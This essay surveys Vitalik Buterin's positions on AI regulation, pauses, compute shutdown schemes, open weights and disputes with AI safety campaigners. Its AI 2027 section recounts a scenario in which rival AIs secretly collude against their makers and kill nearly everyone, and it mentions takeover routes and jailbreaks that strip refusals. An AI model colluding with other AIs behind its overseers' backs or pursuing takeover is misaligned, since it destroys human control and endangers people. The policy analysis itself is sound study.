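He also wanted the definition of AI safety kept narrow. He argued that countries had accepted the United Nations partly because it was weak and did not try to settle every question of human rights. Nuclear inspectors could use intrusive methods because their purpose was clearly defined, but he could not see an equally clear line for AI. He warned that enforcing a pause would probably take something close to global government, and that many factions would then try to take it over for their own ends. A body that banned superintelligence might go on to ban genetic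 enhancement of human intelligence, a technology Buterin favours.

### California's SB 1047

In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill on catastrophic risks from AI. It covered models that cost more than $100 million to train, and versions of them that someone had spent more than $10 million modifying. According to the think tank Brookings, the bill required developers of these models to take reasonable care to prevent harms such as mass casualties or a cyberattack on critical infrastructure causing over $500 million in damage.

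When Elon Musk endorsed the bill in August, Buterin asked what evidence there was that it would restrict open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. He thought the charitable reading was that it aimed to require safety testing and stop the release of models with dangerous capabilities, according to Coinspeaker's *Elon Musk Backs Controversial California AI Safety Bill amid Tech Industry Debate*. He also praised its separate category of "critical harm", which fits his preference for a narrow definition of safety. *イーロン・マスク氏とVitalik氏、米AI規制法案を支持*, from the Japanese cryptocurrency exchange bitbank, reported this praise and counted him as a supporter.

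Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September. Its sponsor, state senator Scott Wiener, said that developers of extremely powerful technology now faced "no binding restrictions from U.S. policymakers", Fortune (2024) reported.

In January 2025 Buterin still rejected the claim that SB 1047 had threatened open source, since he thought even Meta's Llama 3 had probably cost less to train than the bill's $100 million threshold. He criticized the bill for fitting the technology of the moment too closely. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, had just trained a leading model for about $6 million. That figure leaves out earlier research, but it is so far below the threshold that training cost looks like a poor measure of danger.

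The bill's protection for open source had the same weakness. According to *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, anyone who spent less than $10 million modifying a covered model had no obligations, and no government agency could change that limit. This reassured small developers, but it left regulators unable to respond if cheap modifications became dangerous.

Buterin also doubted that regulation would restrain militaries, which he thought were the actors most likely to cause a catastrophe with superintelligent AI. He expected governments to exempt their own armed forces, and the companies working closely with them, from almost any law.

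### Liability

Buterin's first strategy in 2025 was liability, which lets people who suffer harm sue those responsible. Courts can apply it to new technology without a law that specifies a type of model or a price.

Buterin preferred to place liability on users first, because they decide what an AI does. If users have to pay for the harm, they will want tools that follow their intentions closely rather than systems that act independently. Many users couldn't pay for a catastrophe, so he also accepted liability for deployers, who offer AI as a service, and for developers, who build it. He described this as a tax on control, because people who give up control of what they release would owe less than people who keep it.

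Liability works poorly for the largest risks. Suppose a company worth $10 billion runs a one in 1,000 chance each year of causing $1 trillion in damage. The expected harm is $1 billion a year. But the company can't lose more than it owns, so its expected payment is at most $10 million, and it has a financial reason to prevent only 1 percent of the expected harm. After human extinction, no one would be left to sue. Compulsory insurance could narrow the gap for smaller disasters, but it wouldn't help with extinction.

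His most unusual idea was to make owners liable for equipment that an AI hijacks to do catastrophic harm. If an AI broke into a laboratory's machines and used them to make a virus, the laboratory would share the liability. Buterin thought the rule suited d/acc because it would give owners a reason to improve their security. The rule could also ruin a small organisation that took sensible precautions but was still hacked by a far more capable attacker. Buterin cautioned against imposing liability everywhere, because the fear of lawsuits keeps small innovators out.

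### The soft pause

Buterin would support a soft pause if he became convinced that liability was too weak. The aim would be to have the ability to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 percent for a year or two at a critical moment. If computing power grows 2.5-fold a year, a 90 percent cut undoes about 2.5 years of growth and a 99 percent cut about five.

Others had already proposed that governments register AI hardware and verify its location. Buterin added a scheme based on digital signatures, which only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. Manufacturers would put a secure module into every industrial-scale AI chip, and the module would keep the chip running only if it received signatures each week from three major international bodies, at least one of them with no military ties. Any one of these bodies could stop every such chip in the world by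 refusing to sign.

Signatures that worked on one chip would work on all of them, so the bodies could not shut down a rival's data centre while keeping a friendly army's running. The chips could also require cryptographic proof that the signatures had appeared on a blockchain, which would make secret approvals harder. Buterin wanted the all-or-nothing design because he thought a shutdown that relied on legal orders would soon acquire exemptions, above all for militaries.

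The scheme would exclude consumer devices, which is one reason he aimed for 90 to 99 percent rather than 100. He thought the nuisance of going online every week would discourage anyone from extending it to laptops. The system would place little burden on developers until an emergency. Buterin thought limiting everyone equally was better than the plan of Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who wanted the US to win a decisive lead and then make China accept limits.

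Enforcement is a serious problem. Chips already in use have no such module. If total computing power grew 2.5-fold a year and every new chip had one, the old chips would still provide 40 percent of the total after one year and 10 percent after about two and a half years. Only then could the signers cut computing power by 90 percent, and a 99 percent cut would be possible only after about five years. On the short timeline that Buterin was trying to address, governments would have to agree almost immediately. A country with its own chip factories could also leave the module out or try to disable it. Buterin suggested random inspections, but militaries are usually reluctant to admit foreign inspectors.

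The scheme also creates the kind of lever he had warned Wiblin about ten months earlier. The all-or-nothing rule limits abuse, because a body that stopped its enemies' chips would stop its friends' too. But each body could still threaten a worldwide shutdown to extract concessions, and that threat would grow as hospitals and power grids came to depend on AI. Requiring only two of the three signatures would weaken the threat, but no single body could then stop the chips in an emergency.

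Buterin admitted that both strategies have weaknesses and called them stopgaps. He estimated that a laptop will probably be able to do whatever a supercomputer can do today in about five years. A pause was meant to give people time to finish building defences against an AI that might try to take over by hacking computers, releasing a plague, or manipulating people. He argued that a year of work in "wartime mode" can be worth a hundred years of complacency. The rapid development of COVID-19 vaccines gives that claim some support, but people would also have to fit air filters in millions of buildings and replace insecure software around the world, which takes much longer than designing a vaccine.

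## His disagreements with AI safety campaigners and laboratories, 2025 to 2026

In January 2025 Buterin argued that a pause would give people time to build defences. Three months later *AI 2027*, a widely read forecast by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, the blogger Scott Alexander and three others, described a superintelligent AI against which defences made no difference. In its scenario, an American company automates its own AI research in 2027 and soon has superintelligence. In the worse of the two endings, the US keeps racing China, the American and Chinese AIs make a deal without their makers' knowledge, and in mid-2030 their joint successor kills nearly everyone.

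### The response to AI 2027

In July 2025, Buterin published a response to the scenario "AI 2027". Many critics doubted that AI would improve as fast as the scenario predicted, but Buterin accepted the pace for the sake of argument. He objected that "AI 2027" gives the leading AI almost unlimited power to build and destroy, while everyone else defends themselves with roughly the tools of 2025. Yet the scenario also includes cures for cancer and ageing by 2029, and he argued that a world that can cure ageing should also be much better at stopping a plague.

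At the end of the scenario, the AI releases a dozen engineered germs that spread unnoticed, waits until almost everyone carries them, and triggers them with a chemical spray. Buterin estimated that cleaner air could cut the transmission of an airborne disease fourfold. Tests that alert infected people within hours might cut it by another factor of three, and stronger immune defences in the airways by a factor of 1.5, for a combined 18-fold cut. A person with measles infects roughly 12 to 18 others where nobody is immune, so even measles would fall to about one new infection per case or fewer. Buterin's overall range was a 10- to 20-fold cut, and at the low end measles would still spread. The calculation also assumes that people install these defences nearly everywhere. Buterin defended this assumption on the scenario's own terms, arguing that if the strongest AI can cover the prairies with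 factories by 2030, the second-strongest can fit filters and sensors in buildings.

He made similar arguments about hacking and persuasion. Careful programmers leave far fewer bugs per thousand lines of code than they did in 1990, and if they have the same bug-finding AI as attackers, they can remove the remaining bugs before release. The large number of unrepaired flaws in 2026 suggests that the transition will be rougher than this argument implies. Buterin also thought that people targeted by an AI that can talk anyone into anything would have their own AI assistants to check its claims, and that an assistant could expose a false claim even if it was somewhat weaker than the persuader.

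These replies all rely on a second-strongest AI that is on the humans' side, but in the fatal ending no such AI is left by 2030. The merged system runs the factories and weapons, and would presumably run the filters and sensors too. Buterin's defences would help only if people had kept control of them. The disagreement is therefore about an earlier point in the story, when governments hand so much over to one system. Buterin concluded that helping one trusted developer pull far ahead makes that outcome more likely.

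### The break with the Future of Life Institute

In March 2026 Buterin raised the same worry about FLI, the institute he had funded. He said FLI justified its move into politics by the speed of AI progress, arguing that artificial general intelligence, AI that matches people at most intellectual work, was approaching and that someone had to counter the lobbying budgets of the large AI companies. Malwa reported that Buterin feared campaigning on this scale could backfire and lead to authoritarian results.

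His example was FLI's work on biological weapons. Its main approach, as he described it, is to train AI models to refuse requests for help with pathogens and to build DNA synthesis machines that reject orders for dangerous sequences. Buterin called this "very fragile". Users can get around a model's refusals with carefully worded prompts, known as jailbreaks, and anyone with the model's weights can remove the refusals with further training.

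He expected this weakness to lead campaigners towards harsher measures. Refusals work best when a company keeps the model on its own servers, where it can watch for misuse and close gaps, so people who rely on refusals have a reason to want open models banned. A ban in one country doesn't stop developers in another, so the next step is to back one "good-guy AI company" and keep everyone else from reaching its level.

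The technical premise is sound, at least for models that anyone can download. The later steps are predictions about politics, and FLI's record doesn't fit the last prediction. Its October 2025 statement called for a prohibition on superintelligence, which would stop every company, including a favoured one. Campaigners can also treat refusals as one of several layers of protection, since refusals still stop people who lack the skill or patience to get around them.

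Buterin also objected that governments exempt their national security agencies from rules on dangerous technology, although those agencies are often a source of the danger. He cited leaks from government laboratories as an example. He had designed his soft pause to prevent such exemptions. Governments would adopt the soft pause only after a large political effort, so his objection must be to what FLI's campaigns might lead to rather than to political action itself.

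He preferred to spend on cybersecurity, secure hardware and early detection of pandemics, according to CoinCentral's *Vitalik Buterin Distances Himself From Future of Life Institute*. He also warned that AI safety would lose credibility if people came to see it as a tool of rivalry between countries. He praised FLI's "pro-human AI declaration" for uniting conservatives, progressives and libertarians, and people in America, Europe and China, and welcomed its research on how to keep AI from concentrating power. FLI did not immediately answer CoinDesk's questions about his criticism.

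### Scott Alexander's case for Plan C

Buterin next disagreed with Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger he had admired since he was a teenager. In autumn 2026 Alexander wrote a post called *Against SURA*, opposing a position he named "Stop Unilaterally, Raise Awareness". Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, quoted Alexander's definition in full (Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*). It covers companies, employees and countries that are "alignment-pilled", meaning convinced that keeping AI in line with human values is both vital and difficult. Under SURA, such companies should stop even if they expect their rivals to race on, and their employees should quit, including those who work on safety. Such countries should ban or heavily restrict AI progress without waiting for others.

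Alexander would prefer Plan A, a global pause that governments negotiate. He thinks it probably won't happen, and that much of humanity's chance of surviving lies in Plan C, where there is no such pause. Under Plan C, the outcome depends on how much the leading companies care about safety. If everyone who cares resigns, the people who remain will build superintelligence anyway and take less care.

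The argument depends on how likely Plan C is to go well, as a calculation with invented numbers shows. Suppose Plan A, a global pause, has a 10 percent chance of happening and a 90 percent chance of going well if it does, and that Plan C otherwise follows and goes well half the time. The total chance of a good outcome is 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.5, or 54 percent. If mass resignations raise the chance of a pause to 15 percent but cut Plan C's chance of going well by a tenth, to 45 percent, the total falls to about 52 percent and Alexander is right. If Plan C's initial chance of going well is only 20 percent, the same resignations raise the total from 27 to about 29 percent.

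Mowshowitz thought Alexander's strongest point was that Plan A may fail and people need a fallback. But he expected reasonable forms of SURA to help even Plan C on balance, because efforts to raise the alarm and to make companies careful can support each other. Alexander believes SURA harms even the chances of a global pause.

The AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving objected that Alexander had picked a weak version of a unilateral pause. Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, proposed that one company stop its research on more powerful models, move the staff to safety and products, and resume if no other company follows. A company can define such a pause to suit its own teams, which is much easier than agreeing on a definition with rivals. If the pause fails, the company loses its position only temporarily, so Alexander's argument against stopping for good has much less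 force here.

Two technical leaders at Anthropic, Nicholas Marwell and Sholto Douglas, have also made Alexander's point about rivals. They said on a podcast that any real slowdown must be global and trustworthy, and that the US could not accept slowing down while China continued. The Chinese business site Huxiu carried their remarks in October (虎嗅网's *Anthropic核心技术负责人称蒸馏会毁掉前沿研发，中美AI竞赛不会单边暂停* (2026)).

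### Buterin's test: what if everyone did this?

Buterin (2026) replied to Alexander on 28 November in *Contra Scott on SURA*, with "medium confidence". In his summary of Plan C, the safety-minded companies first race to widen their lead over the others. Just before AI becomes dangerously superintelligent, they agree among themselves to pause and put all their effort into making one AI safe. They release it at the last moment before the others catch up.

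He judged the plan by a principle he had learned from Alexander's essays, that people should act in ways that would make the world better if everyone did the same. In one essay, Alexander calls violence a symmetric weapon because it works equally well for good and bad people, and logical argument an asymmetric one because, in good conditions, it favours whoever is right. Buterin considers building a decisive lead in AI a symmetric weapon. Any company or country can believe that it is the good side, and several may have equally good reasons to. He thought Plan C was functionally almost the same as the openly nationalist case for racing ahead.

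Plan C does badly on this test because a lead is relative. Suppose two laboratories are each two years from dangerous AI. If only one speeds up by six months, it gains six months to spend on safety, but if both do, neither gains a lead and dangerous AI arrives six months earlier.

Alexander's version avoids this if the safety-minded companies keep their agreement to pause together. Buterin doubted that they would trust one another enough to do so. Each might see a rival's faster work or looser safeguards as a threat, and the pressure to stay ahead would encourage secrecy, according to EconoTimes' *Buterin Says Closed AI Race Could Put Global Power in Few Hands* (2026). The lead may also be too short to be useful. The LessWrong contributor CA23 expected Anthropic to have a lead of less than a month to use (*Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, 2026).

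Buterin traced the disagreement to a change in the culture around AI in the San Francisco Bay Area, from "large-coalition" to "small-coalition" thinking. He said technologists used to favour open-source software and internet protocols that anyone could use without permission, but now argue about which company, country or elite should control AI. He pointed to the laboratories' plans for sharing the wealth from AI, which concentrate on the laboratories' own countries and would leave most people elsewhere without a legally binding claim, according to EconoTimes' *Vitalik Buterin Calls for AI Safeguards Beyond One Company* (2026).

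Alexander replied on X within days, and *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026) quotes part of his reply. He repeated that his first choice is a mutual pause that includes governments, and his second is a pause among the most safety-minded companies. He accepted that the companies might fail to agree, but saw no reason to respond by pressing the better side to surrender. He wrote that people who hate war don't ask Ukraine's soldiers to desert, and that people who want a world without nuclear weapons don't ask one country to give them up while its enemies keep theirs.

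Ben Pace offered other comparisons. In one, drug cartels in Mexico are arming to overthrow the government, and a citizen militia arms to overthrow it first, promising to arrest the cartels and restore democracy afterwards. Pace asked whether a government that had stopped the cartels should then reward the militia. In another, a company working on AI safety decides to build a doomsday device because its staff are better people than the staff of the rival building one.

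The two sets of comparisons differ in what happens if the better side wins. A Ukrainian victory would not endanger Ukrainians, but a superintelligence that its makers can't control is dangerous whoever builds it, so Pace's cases are closer to AI in this respect. But the Mexican government in his example can stop both groups, while Alexander is asking what to do when nobody can. Buterin's test has a similar gap. The race might well slow down if every worried employee in the world resigned, but if only the most conscientious did, their companies would lose the people most likely to object to a reckless decision. The case for resigning is therefore strongest when it persuades many people at once or brings governments closer to a pause.

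### Open-weight models

Buterin's dislike of small coalitions also explains his sympathy for developers of open-weight models, many of whom are Chinese. He argued that their models reduce the advantage of closed laboratories and give more people access to defensive tools. A country that can run a good model itself doesn't need a foreign company's permission to use one. He did not want people to judge these developers, in China or elsewhere, as if they were all the same.

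The label he had in mind was "distillation attackers". Distillation means training a model on the answers of a stronger one, which is far cheaper than developing the same abilities independently. Marwell argued that it copies the abilities of frontier models without advancing them. 虎嗅网 reported that a single training run may in future cost between $10 billion and $1 trillion, which companies can't recover if anyone can copy the result cheaply. If he is right, distillation weakens the financial reason to race, which people who want slower progress might welcome. It also undermines Plan C, because a lead soon disappears if others can copy it.

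The main argument against open weights is that once people have downloaded them, nobody can recall them or monitor how attackers use them. A company that discovers a dangerous ability in a hosted model, by contrast, can block the requests or withdraw the model. Buterin's own criticism of FLI strengthens this argument, because if further training removes a model's refusals, publishing a model that can help make a weapon gives that help to anyone able to retrain it.

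Unreleased models found cryptographic weaknesses in autumn 2026, which shows how much unforeseen AI abilities can matter. In *AI #197*, Mowshowitz (2026) wrote on 3 December that AI will gain abilities nobody considered in advance, and that some could have terrifying consequences, especially if closed American models did not have a large lead.

Buterin's case is stronger for abilities that defenders can counter quickly. Wide access to a bug-finding model helps thousands of programmers repair their own software, rather than only those the model's owner selects. His case is much weaker for biology, where one release could do harm for years before filters and vaccines were ready everywhere. The choice can differ between models, as it did in his 2024 proposal to exempt those small enough for consumer hardware.

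### Sharing control of the most dangerous models

In the essay, Buterin also addressed people who expect superintelligence soon and distrust open weights, but still reject rule by a small group. He suggested a "transparent sandbox" that would physically split a model's weights across several jurisdictions, so that no organisation holds them all, combined with cryptographic checks and cross-border oversight.

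The simplest way to split a model is by its layers, the stages of calculation it runs to produce each word. Three countries could each hold a third of the layers and pass the intermediate results along. If each transfer takes a tenth of a second, each word takes at least 0.3 seconds, which is slow but usable. Any country can stop the model by refusing to run its layers. But each country holds part of the actual weights, so a thief who stole all three parts could reassemble the model.

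Another method splits each weight into numbers that are meaningless alone and gives one to each holder. A weight of 0.7, for example, can be split into a random number, 5.2, and the remainder, −4.5. In the parts of a model that only multiply and add, two holders can each calculate with their own numbers and combine the results. Other steps require them to exchange messages. If a model had 100 layers and each layer required one exchange lasting a tenth of a second, generating one word would take ten seconds, a delay that a company racing its competitors would be reluctant to accept.

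Cryptographic checks could show that nobody has secretly replaced the model. A hash is a short code calculated from a file, and in practice any change to the file changes the code. Inspectors could compare the hash of each part with the one they had approved. A match would prove that the model is the same, but not that it is safe. The holders could also collude. For the sandbox to work, countries in a race would first have to agree to build their most powerful AI together, and Alexander's preferred global pause would also need their agreement.

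In Buterin's view, individual employees who think their company's work is too dangerous can resign and publicly explain why, as SURA asks. EconoTimes reported that he also offered employees less confrontational options, such as moving to work devoted entirely to social benefit or leaving the field with dignity.
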